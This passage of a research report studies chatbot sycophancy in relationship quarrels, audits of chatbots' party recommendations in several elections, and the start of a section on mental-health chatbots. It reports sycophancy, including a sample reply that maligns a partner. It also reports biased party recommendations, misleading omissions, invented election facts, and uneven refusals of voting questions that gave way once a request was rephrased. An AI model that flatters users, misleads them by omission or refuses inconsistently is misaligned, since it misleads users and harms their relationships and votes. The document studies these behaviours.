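Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. On a test that used advice questions and Reddit quarrels, the models scored 41% to 53% for sycophancy after pre-training, about 75% to 84% after learning to imitate good answers, and 74% to 88% after the rating stage. Across three tests and three models, the rating stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

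These results are consistent with the mathematics, which describes how ratings can amplify agreement but not how much agreement there was beforehand. Larger commercial models may differ from the three that Yang and colleagues tested. If the results also hold for those models, developers bear more of the responsibility for the flattery, because they choose the answers that a model imitates, and they could not attribute it to users' preferences.

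### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known study of sycophancy in personal disputes is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. Its lead author, Myra Cheng, took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to write break-up texts, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The researchers first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. They used another model to judge whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

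On 3,027 general advice questions, people approved 39% of the time, and the models approved 48% more than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

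According to the paper's headline figure, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because Stanford University attributes the figure to the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase would be impossible to calculate. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time on general advice.

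That rate leaves out replies that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model clearly did one or the other on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The human answers were also limited to top-voted Reddit replies and advice from professional columnists, which probably reflect American norms, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The published paper reports similar results when paid online workers judged the Reddit posts.

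Another weakness of the Reddit figure is that 51% could reflect poor judgement as easily as a tendency to please users, since a model choosing at random would side with half of the posters. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, points out in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that changing a post's pronouns or tone can reverse a model's verdict.

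A better test gives the model each person's account of the same quarrel separately and counts how often it clears the person telling the story both times. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, but random verdicts would clear both people only 25% of the time. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of quarrels on its public chat site and in 82.3% through its interface for software developers.

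DeepSeek's result on that test was an exception. Across the models and measures, the public versions were usually more sycophantic, with odds ratios as high as 7.56, which would raise a rate of 50% to 88%. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through developer interfaces. Those studies may therefore underestimate how much chatbots agree with ordinary users.

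Some of what is classified as sycophancy in these tests may be tact. Three of Klem and Peters' four measures assess whether a reply validates the user, softens its guidance or accepts the user's description of events. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite blunt Reddit comments to acknowledge the original poster's point of view. The rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic, even though they kept their verdict in 97.9% of cases and still told the posters they were wrong. In a separate experiment, 200 people rated tactful versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought posters would be more likely to listen to them.

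*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same kind of reply can be good communication in one conversation and harmful in another, so better detection software cannot settle what counts as sycophancy. This objection applies less to the *Science* study, which counted explicit approval of an action and ignored tone. Even by that measure, a chatbot should sometimes approve, because people often ask about things they were right to do. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore uses the human approval rate as its target for general advice.

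Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back or gave many one-sided details. It then had the model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

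### What agreement does to someone in a quarrel

Suppose a woman's boyfriend has barely spoken to her for two weeks, and she reads the messages on his phone while he is in the shower. She finds nothing, but he catches her and goes to stay with his brother. That night she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong.

A chatbot that agrees with the user might reply: "After two weeks of silence, anyone would need answers. Walking out shows you how he deals with honesty." One that disagrees might reply: "The silence must have hurt, but reading his messages broke his trust. You could apologise for that, then ask him what has been wrong."

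Both replies sympathise with her. The reply that agrees with her also makes a claim about his character based only on her account, and gives her no reason to ring him. If he went quiet because his father is ill, she may spend a week waiting for his apology while he waits for hers. The other reply gives her a reason to ring him that evening, when she may learn that his father is ill.

Cheng and colleagues compared replies of these two kinds in three experiments with 2,405 participants, and registered their main analyses in advance. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether they said it came from a person or an AI system. In the third experiment, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and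 discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeing chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

The table gives the average difference, on seven-point scales, between people who got agreement and people who got disagreement. The percentages are relative to the group that got disagreement.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
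|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Willingness to repair meant willingness to apologise, try to improve the situation or change something about oneself. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them and knew things they had not told the chatbot. Neither a warm tone nor the label on the reply significantly affected either outcome.

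Participants also preferred the chatbot that agreed. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Yet Stanford University reports that they rated the agreeing and disagreeing models as equally objective. One reason may be that the agreeing models seldom told users explicitly that they were right. When a man asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

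Agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may be why they make people less willing to apologise, but the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not test it separately.

### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments mostly measured intentions, and people who say they would apologise may not do it. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with. Writing a letter for a study is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody followed the real couples to see whether they made up.

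It is also unclear whether the agreeing chatbot misled the people who discussed their own quarrels. The crowd had judged the participant to be at fault in the imagined quarrels, but no outsider had judged who was to blame in the live chats, and some of those participants may well have been in the right. A woman who apologises every time her partner shouts at her could be better off feeling more in the right and less willing to repair things.

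The experiments also had no neutral group. One chatbot approved of the user and the other disapproved, so the gap between their effects may come from flattery raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that such a comparison cannot show how a chatbot affects people who would otherwise have decided alone.

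Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included people who decided alone. They gave 1,500 participants a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not chatted. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but did not drive them apart. More than 80% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

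Conlon and Schwardmann think that users discount the flattery and keep the information. That works for investing, where a chatbot can supply facts the user lacks. In a quarrel, the missing information is usually the other person's account, which the chatbot doesn't have either. The result is therefore good evidence against the general fear that agreeable chatbots make people more extreme, but it is less reassuring about relationship advice.

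A series of studies with a neutral chatbot addresses the question more directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a second model to remove approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. Those who got agreement blamed the other person no more than those who got neutral replies, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Some participants may have read the neutral replies as approval, and Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes. Still, the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap in the *Science* experiments.

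The same team found small effects over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to talk to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or to use none. At the end, people with the agreeing chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people. The team had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so everyday use may have less effect.

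Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote a commentary on the *Science* study, told Scientific American that the friction of asking real people feels bad but teaches us something. The three-week results fit her worry that agreeable chatbots make this friction harder to bear. But those results concern how people felt about their relationships, so they don't show that anyone's relationship got worse.

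The studies also differ on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing chatbot, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to; they did not say its advice was more useful. In the economic experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide but dislike any more than that. They may also want more agreement when discussing their own behaviour than when choosing an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models and found no tendency for newer ones to be more sycophantic, so competition does not seem to be steadily pushing companies to make chatbots more agreeable.

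### Whether unintended flattery is manipulation

If manipulation requires intention, neither the chatbot nor a developer who failed to notice its flattery is manipulating users. If carelessness is enough, whether the developer is manipulating them depends on what it knew. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 but did not test for it before release. Since then, no large developer can plausibly call the problem unforeseeable. A company that measures flattery, learns that users come back for it and leaves it in place is at least careless about whether its advice gives people good reasons. Training a model to flatter less, as Anthropic did, is evidence against such carelessness, even if some flattery remains.

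Susser and colleagues would also ask whether the influence is hidden. Participants who rated the agreeing chatbot as no less objective had evidently not recognised the flattery, even though they could read every word of it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people about the flattery weakens its effect. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an agreeing chatbot, and showed some of them a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong.

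The warning reduced people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, although the experiment could have missed a very small effect. Knowing in general that a chatbot flatters its users is apparently not enough to work out which parts of a reply to ignore. If people cannot correct for an influence even after a warning, it is hard to excuse it by saying that they could see it.

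The wording of the reply also matters. The DeepMind team's list of eight manipulative cues includes maligning other people but not flattery. The invented reply about the phone goes from flattering the woman to maligning her boyfriend when it comforts her by criticising how he "deals with honesty". It also meets El-Sayed and colleagues' condition of misrepresenting information, because it presents a guess about him as something his behaviour has shown, when the chatbot knows him only from her account. Telling her that two weeks of silence must have been painful neither maligns him nor misrepresents information, even if she likes hearing it.

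## Voting recommendations and how accurately chatbots match voters to parties

A chatbot's voting advice is easier to check than its verdict on a couple's quarrel, because parties publish manifestos, vote on the record and answer questionnaires. Researchers can give a chatbot a voter's opinions, ask which party fits them, and compare its answer with the result from a voting advice application, an older tool that matches voters to parties using a published calculation.

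### How a voting advice application scores parties

A voting advice application is a website that asks voters for their views on a few dozen policy statements and ranks the parties by how closely their positions match. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, an article for Euronews, describe StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands, which ask 30 questions each, and the Wahl-O-Mat in Germany. A simple version of the scoring rule is:

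agreement = 1 − (sum of |voter's answer − party's answer|) / (number of statements × largest possible gap)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. In the invented example below, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree", so the largest possible gap is 4. Over five statements, the gaps can add up to at most 20.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
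|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rent increases | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Spend more on schools | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Build nuclear power stations | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Widen the motorways | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of gaps | | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Agreement | | 75% | 85% | 50% |

Party A's gaps are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5, so its match score is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Party B has the highest score, at 85%.

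But if this voter cares most about rent and schools, Party B may be the wrong answer, since Party A agrees with the voter completely on both. Some applications therefore give more weight to the issues a voter considers important. If the rent and school statements count double, the largest possible total rises to 28, and Party A overtakes Party B by 82% to 79%. The result also depends on which statements are included. With equal weights and no statement about the voting age, the two parties would tie at 81%.

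Voting advice applications are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss platform Smartvote showing that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of distance substantially changed the recommendations. But when the rule is published, a voter or journalist who dislikes the result can redo the calculation and see which choice produced it.

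### What a chatbot does with the same question

If someone tells a chatbot only that they care about rent and schools, they haven't told it their position on either. A person who cares about rent may want a cap on it, or may be a landlord who opposes one. The chatbot can either ask for the person's positions or guess them. If it searches the web, its reply also depends on the pages it finds, so rewording the question can change the answer. Even with the same wording, it can recommend different parties on different days, because the software picks each word partly at random.

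Atkinson and Saproza (2026) note in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that chatbots tend to answer much as a voting advice application does, by comparing the voter's opinions and priorities with the parties' positions. However, nobody can say with certainty why a chatbot recommended a particular party to a particular voter.

A test during Hungary's 2026 election campaign found that chatbots' voting advice could be very unstable. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* describes how the civil-liberties group Liberties took questions from a Hungarian voting advice application and wrote five sets of beliefs, each exactly matching one of the five parties. Researchers gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini 20 times each, asking directly which party to vote for in ten runs and asking for a percentage match with every party in the other ten, for a total of 200 runs.

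Both chatbots often failed to pick the matching party. They could give the same party very different percentages from one run to the next, whereas the formula would have given the same percentages every time. The list of parties in the reply also changed often.

The chatbots usually recognised beliefs that fit Fidesz, but they often matched beliefs that fit its rival, Tisza, to other parties or ignored Tisza altogether. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. Simon does not claim that the bad advice affected the result, but she worries about what it might do in a closer election.

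### Which parties chatbots recommend too often

The Dutch Data Protection Authority ran a larger test before the general election of October 2025. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, and compared their advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In 56% of cases the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. De León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that the combined share was over 80% for one chatbot.

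Every party had the same number of profiles, so an accurate chatbot would have spread its recommendations fairly evenly. Instead, according to Joost van der Burgt of the Dutch authority, one party on each side of the political spectrum "sucked up" the votes on that side. He suggests that a language model picks what looks like a safe choice for that side and fails to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

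Name recognition may partly explain why the chatbots favoured the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, the parties forecast to win the most seats, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported that the Christian Democratic CDA was closing in on the PVV in the polls, yet the chatbots almost never suggested the CDA, even for profiles that matched it. They recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often.

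Atkinson and Saproza tested a chatbot on the opinions of 6,022 real voters who had completed a survey after Germany's 2025 federal election. Each voter had rated three issues (taxes and public spending, immigration, and climate change) on a scale from 1 to 11 and said how important each one was to them. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked which party each person should support. They then calculated each voter's best match with a weighted formula like the one above, using political scientists' estimates of where the parties stood.

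Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. When it chose differently, it usually picked a party on the same side of politics. It recommended the far-right AfD to many voters whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and the centre-left SPD to most voters whom the formula had matched with the far-left Die Linke. As a result, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% for the formula, and Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%.

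Gemini did better when the researchers compared its advice with how people had voted. For just over half of the voters, it picked a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen. For just over a third, it picked the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it picked a worse match. The improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. People with little education or interest in politics seldom use voting advice applications, so a chatbot may help voters whom those applications don't reach.

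The comparison gives Gemini an advantage, however, because the researchers gave it only three issues and scored it on the same three. A voter who rejected the closest party because of its leader, its record in government or its plans for pensions counts as badly matched. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and regard the improvement as a first test. They don't know why Gemini favours the AfD. The party may appear more often in Gemini's training text, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to match voters who want less immigration with the AfD.

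Researchers in Denmark had several chatbots fill in questionnaires written for Danish election candidates in 2022 and 2026, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release about the study. The answers placed all the chatbots at the centre or left of centre. The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party for each.

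The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as their first choice. A general lean to the left would not explain this pattern or why Gemini favoured the AfD.

### Japan's election and the Communist Party

The largest audit covered Japan's general election of February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 questions to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. Each question came from an invented voter who gave their sex, their region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Most also stated a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues, such as nuclear power or defence spending,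 and said that issue mattered most to them. The prompt listed 11 parties, with instructions to search the web and choose one party.

Opinions affected which party the chatbots recommended far more than sex or place did. Depending on the model, chatbots were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to an invented voter who opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution than to one who gave no opinion. Several other left-leaning opinions had similarly large effects.

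For these voters, a voting advice application would have had only one statement to compare, so it would have given the same score to every party that shared the voter's position. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one, most often the Social Democrats. The models nevertheless kept favouring the Communists over the parties that would have tied with them.

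The Communist Party told the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that it neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening ties with China, while the Social Democrats and the right-leaning Innovation party both agreed. Those two parties were therefore closer matches for a voter who called for dialogue and cooperation with China. Yet GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists to such a voter 60 percentage points more often than to one who gave no opinion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 42 points more often. The other three models recommended the Communists about as often in both cases.

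Miyazaki and Hall think the cause is which sources the models can reach. Many Japanese newspapers block AI systems from their websites, but the Communist Party's site is fully open and includes the party's newspaper, Akahata. The party's site was among the three most cited by GPT-5 Mini and by each of the two versions of Grok they tested. In a separate experiment, they asked models to sort web addresses into news and public relations, and the models sometimes labelled party pages as news. That label is not clearly wrong for Akahata, which has a masthead, signed editorials and articles that look like those in a commercial paper.

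Other results in the same paper suggest that open web pages are only part of the explanation. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, but produced some of the strongest shifts to the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test after the election with web search switched off. The shift became much smaller for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but persisted in the other two models they retested. In three more powerful models, it was about as large without search as with it. The shift was 60 points without search and 56 with it for GPT-5.4, 40 and 46 for Grok 4.20, and 42 and 43 for Claude Opus 4.6. These models must have learned the association in training, perhaps from the same open pages.

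Among voters who gave no opinion, three of the five models in the main study recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party to between 41% and 50%, and four of the five hardly ever named the Communists. The models' advice therefore became lopsided only once a voter expressed a left-leaning view, and did not reflect a fixed preference for the left.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to recommend any party in more than half of the cases where the voter gave no opinion. GPT-5 Mini also refused voters with right-leaning opinions more often than those with left-leaning ones (21% versus 16%), and it refused 38% of those who wanted fewer foreign workers.

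### What invented voters leave out

In Hungary and Denmark, the researchers based their invented voters on the positions of parties or candidates. Few real people agree with one party on everything, and many hold views that fall between two parties. A chatbot may find those people harder to match, although recommending their second-best party also does them less harm. By contrast, the invented Japanese voters each expressed only one opinion, so the chatbot had to infer their other views.

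In real conversations, people also ask follow-up questions, object to answers and use accounts that remember earlier chats, and they rarely rate their views from 1 to 11. Miyazaki and Hall accessed the models through the developer interface, and the public version of a chatbot can behave differently, as Klem and Peters found for sycophancy.

None of the audits can show how many votes a biased chatbot changes, because that depends on how many people ask it for a recommendation and how many follow it. If a chatbot recommended one party 10 percentage points too often, roughly as Gemini did with the AfD, and 1% of voters asked it and half of them followed its recommendation, the party would gain about 0.05% of the vote. If 10% asked and all of them followed it, the party would gain 1%, enough to decide a close election. Both calculations assume that these voters would otherwise have chosen the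 party that the formula gave them, but many would not have.

### What voters learn from chatbots

People can also use a chatbot to understand the issues and then choose a party themselves. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well this works in a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants first rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

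Participants came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, especially on the topics they had researched. They learned almost exactly as much from the chatbot as from the search engine, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. AISI concludes that fears about chatbots misinforming voters may be somewhat exaggerated, but notes that it tested only a few models in short sessions in one country. The trials covered political issues and did not test whether people learned where the parties stood.

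Chatbots look worse in tests of the answers themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 36% figure is easier to interpret, because a single weak source may be enough to fail the broader test.

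The think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before Scotland's 2026 election. According to Local Government Lawyer, the services' errors included the wrong date for election day, wrong information about whether voters needed identification, a candidate who did not exist and an invented expenses scandal.

These findings do not contradict AISI's. A reply can contain a wrong date and still leave the reader better informed about immigration, and search engines also lead people to pages with mistakes. But a wrong election date does more harm than a wrong statistic about asylum, because someone who turns up a day late cannot vote.

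Several teams have tried to reduce such errors by building chatbots for elections. Michel Schimpf, who launched one called Wahl.Chat before the 2025 German election, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed their question. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* describes a similar chatbot, which bases its replies on passages it looks up in official party documents.

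The second chatbot's developers tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not support a party. Macdonald (2026) reports that the participants learned a good deal about the parties' positions but did not become more likely to support one. This is reassuring about manipulation, though slightly disappointing for anyone who hoped that better information would lead young people to a party.

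A chatbot also has an advantage over a questionnaire, because people can ask it what a statement means. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University points out that users of the Wahl-O-Mat who don't understand ten of its 38 statements end up answering at random, which makes the result less accurate however good the matching formula is. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a prototype voting advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward. They were judging their own knowledge, though, and people who already used chatbots every day had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain.

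### How Americans used chatbots in the 2026 midterms

An American ballot can contain dozens of contests, many with little press coverage, and voters asked chatbots mainly to save time. *'Who should I vote for?'*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Californian who had to choose among 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates shared his values, and finished in under half an hour. A Baltimore voter who had spent about 20 hours researching the previous election needed one hour this time, including some time checking the links Claude gave him.

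David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his choices. This may be the most sensible way to use a chatbot for a small election, because he gave it a good source instead of relying on it to find one.

Without such a source, the chatbot depends on what candidates and reporters have put online. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks this favours candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Some campaigns already write material with chatbots in mind. Velez also asks what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. All the audits above tested advice about national parties, so they give little idea of how accurate chatbots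 are about school board elections.

Companies used to have their chatbots avoid questions about how to vote. Before the 2024 presidential election, as Atkinson and Saproza note, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked. In 2026, chatbots often still declined at first but helped when the user rephrased the question. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but it declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

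Taylor had set the goal herself, so Claude was giving tactical advice, not its own opinion of the candidates. The formula could not have helped her because it compares positions and does not account for who is likely to win. Still, Claude gave her the name she asked for after first refusing, so the refusal seems to have been a weak safeguard.

NPR describes a more careful exchange. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, remembered ChatGPT once refusing to discuss politics with him. In September 2026 it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but said it should not tell him how to vote. It had found little about one Senate candidate's views on immigration, and said it had avoided assuming without evidence that she held typical Democratic positions.

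Johnson also called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, fears that a chatbot may select facts that support a voter's existing leanings, leaving people more confident without having learned much. Rand likewise warns that chatbots describe candidates from the voter's own perspective. Sycophancy probably does less harm here than in advice about a quarrel, because a voter can look up a candidate's record. But few voters who use a chatbot to cut their research from 20 hours to one will check every contest.

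### What the companies' safeguards measure

For practical questions, such as when and where to vote, Anthropic and OpenAI direct users to official or specialist sources. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that links American users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. Because a model's training text soon goes out of date, Anthropic also checked whether its models search the web when someone asks about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT uses voting information from the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages.

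These measures should prevent some of the mistakes that Demos found, such as a wrong election date, but they have much less effect on which party a chatbot recommends.

Anthropic's neutrality scores do not settle that question either. Anthropic gives its models prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether they respond with equal care. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias tests whether its models remain objective when answering political questions.

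A chatbot could do very well on a test like Anthropic's and still match voters badly. It might write equally thoughtful replies to people on the left and on the right, but recommend the same party to everyone on the left. To detect this, a company would need to give the chatbot many voters' opinions and compare its choices with a formula's, party by party, as Atkinson and Saproza did. The company would also have to repeat the test in each country, since the chatbots favoured different parties in the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark and Japan.

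Anthropic tested whether Claude refuses harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and helps with legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. It reports scores of 100% and 99.8% on 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The test doesn't measure the accuracy of voting advice.

### When bad voting advice becomes manipulation

Advice is inaccurate if it names the wrong party, and biased if its mistakes keep favouring the same parties. Biased errors affect an election more than random ones, which partly cancel out across parties, although each misdirected voter has still received bad advice. If a chatbot's errors all favoured Germany's AfD, for example, the party would gain votes overall.

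Bias alone is not manipulation under a definition that requires intent. According to The Jakarta Post, the Dutch authority said the chatbots it tested were not deliberately biased and attributed their failings to the way chatbots work. No one has produced evidence that a company wanted Japanese voters to support the Communist Party, and three competing American firms would be unlikely to share that goal.

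Carelessness is harder to rule out, because chatbot companies have had public evidence of lopsided recommendations since at least October 2025. If a company lets its chatbot name parties and tests only whether the replies are even-handed, it has not checked whether the chatbot gives voters good reasons. Disclaimers do not solve the problem. In Hungary, both chatbots often said they could not tell users how to vote and then ranked the parties. Simon suspects that the cautious opening made the ranking seem more trustworthy.

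A recommendation can also mislead by omission. If a chatbot tells a voter who opposes amending the constitution that the Communist Party is the best match, but doesn't mention that the Social Democrats hold the same position, the voter gets a false picture of the choice, even though every statement about the Communists may be true. Such a reply comes close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

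Atkinson and Saproza warn that chatbots could at worst become tools for nudging voters towards the "right" parties while appearing neutral. Users would have little chance of noticing. If Gemini recommended the AfD to a voter, its reply would look much the same whether the recommendation came from its training text or from a hidden instruction, and the voter could not recalculate the match to check it.

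## Mental-health support, its benefits and its effect on false or harmful beliefs

A voter can check a chatbot's recommendation against party manifestos in an evening, but someone who asks how to stop panicking at work can judge the answer only by how they feel over the next few weeks. Even then, they can't know how they would have felt without the advice, since low moods often lift on their own.

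### Why people in distress turn to chatbots

Professional mental-health care is scarce, with a global median of 13 workers for every 100,000 people (cited in Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*), and treatment is expensive (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*). Someone who is anxious and sleeping badly may wait a long time for an appointment, but can use a chatbot at three in the morning for little or no money.

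YouGov's survey of regular users found that some people would also rather not tell another person. Some may not want to burden others, as the title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental-health concerns, suggests. According to the study, many people never choose a mental-health product. They already use a chatbot for writing or everyday questions, and at some point they tell it how they feel.

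The US public is doubtful about using chatbots for mental-health support. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite. For stress, 29% thought they did more to hurt and 22% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, yet 49% of them thought chatbots did more harm than good to lonely people. These are opinions about other people's use, so they are weak evidence of the actual effects.

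### Three kinds of product

Someone in distress can turn to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, or a purpose-built therapy program. Therapy programs deliver a particular psychological treatment, usually to people who have signed up for it.

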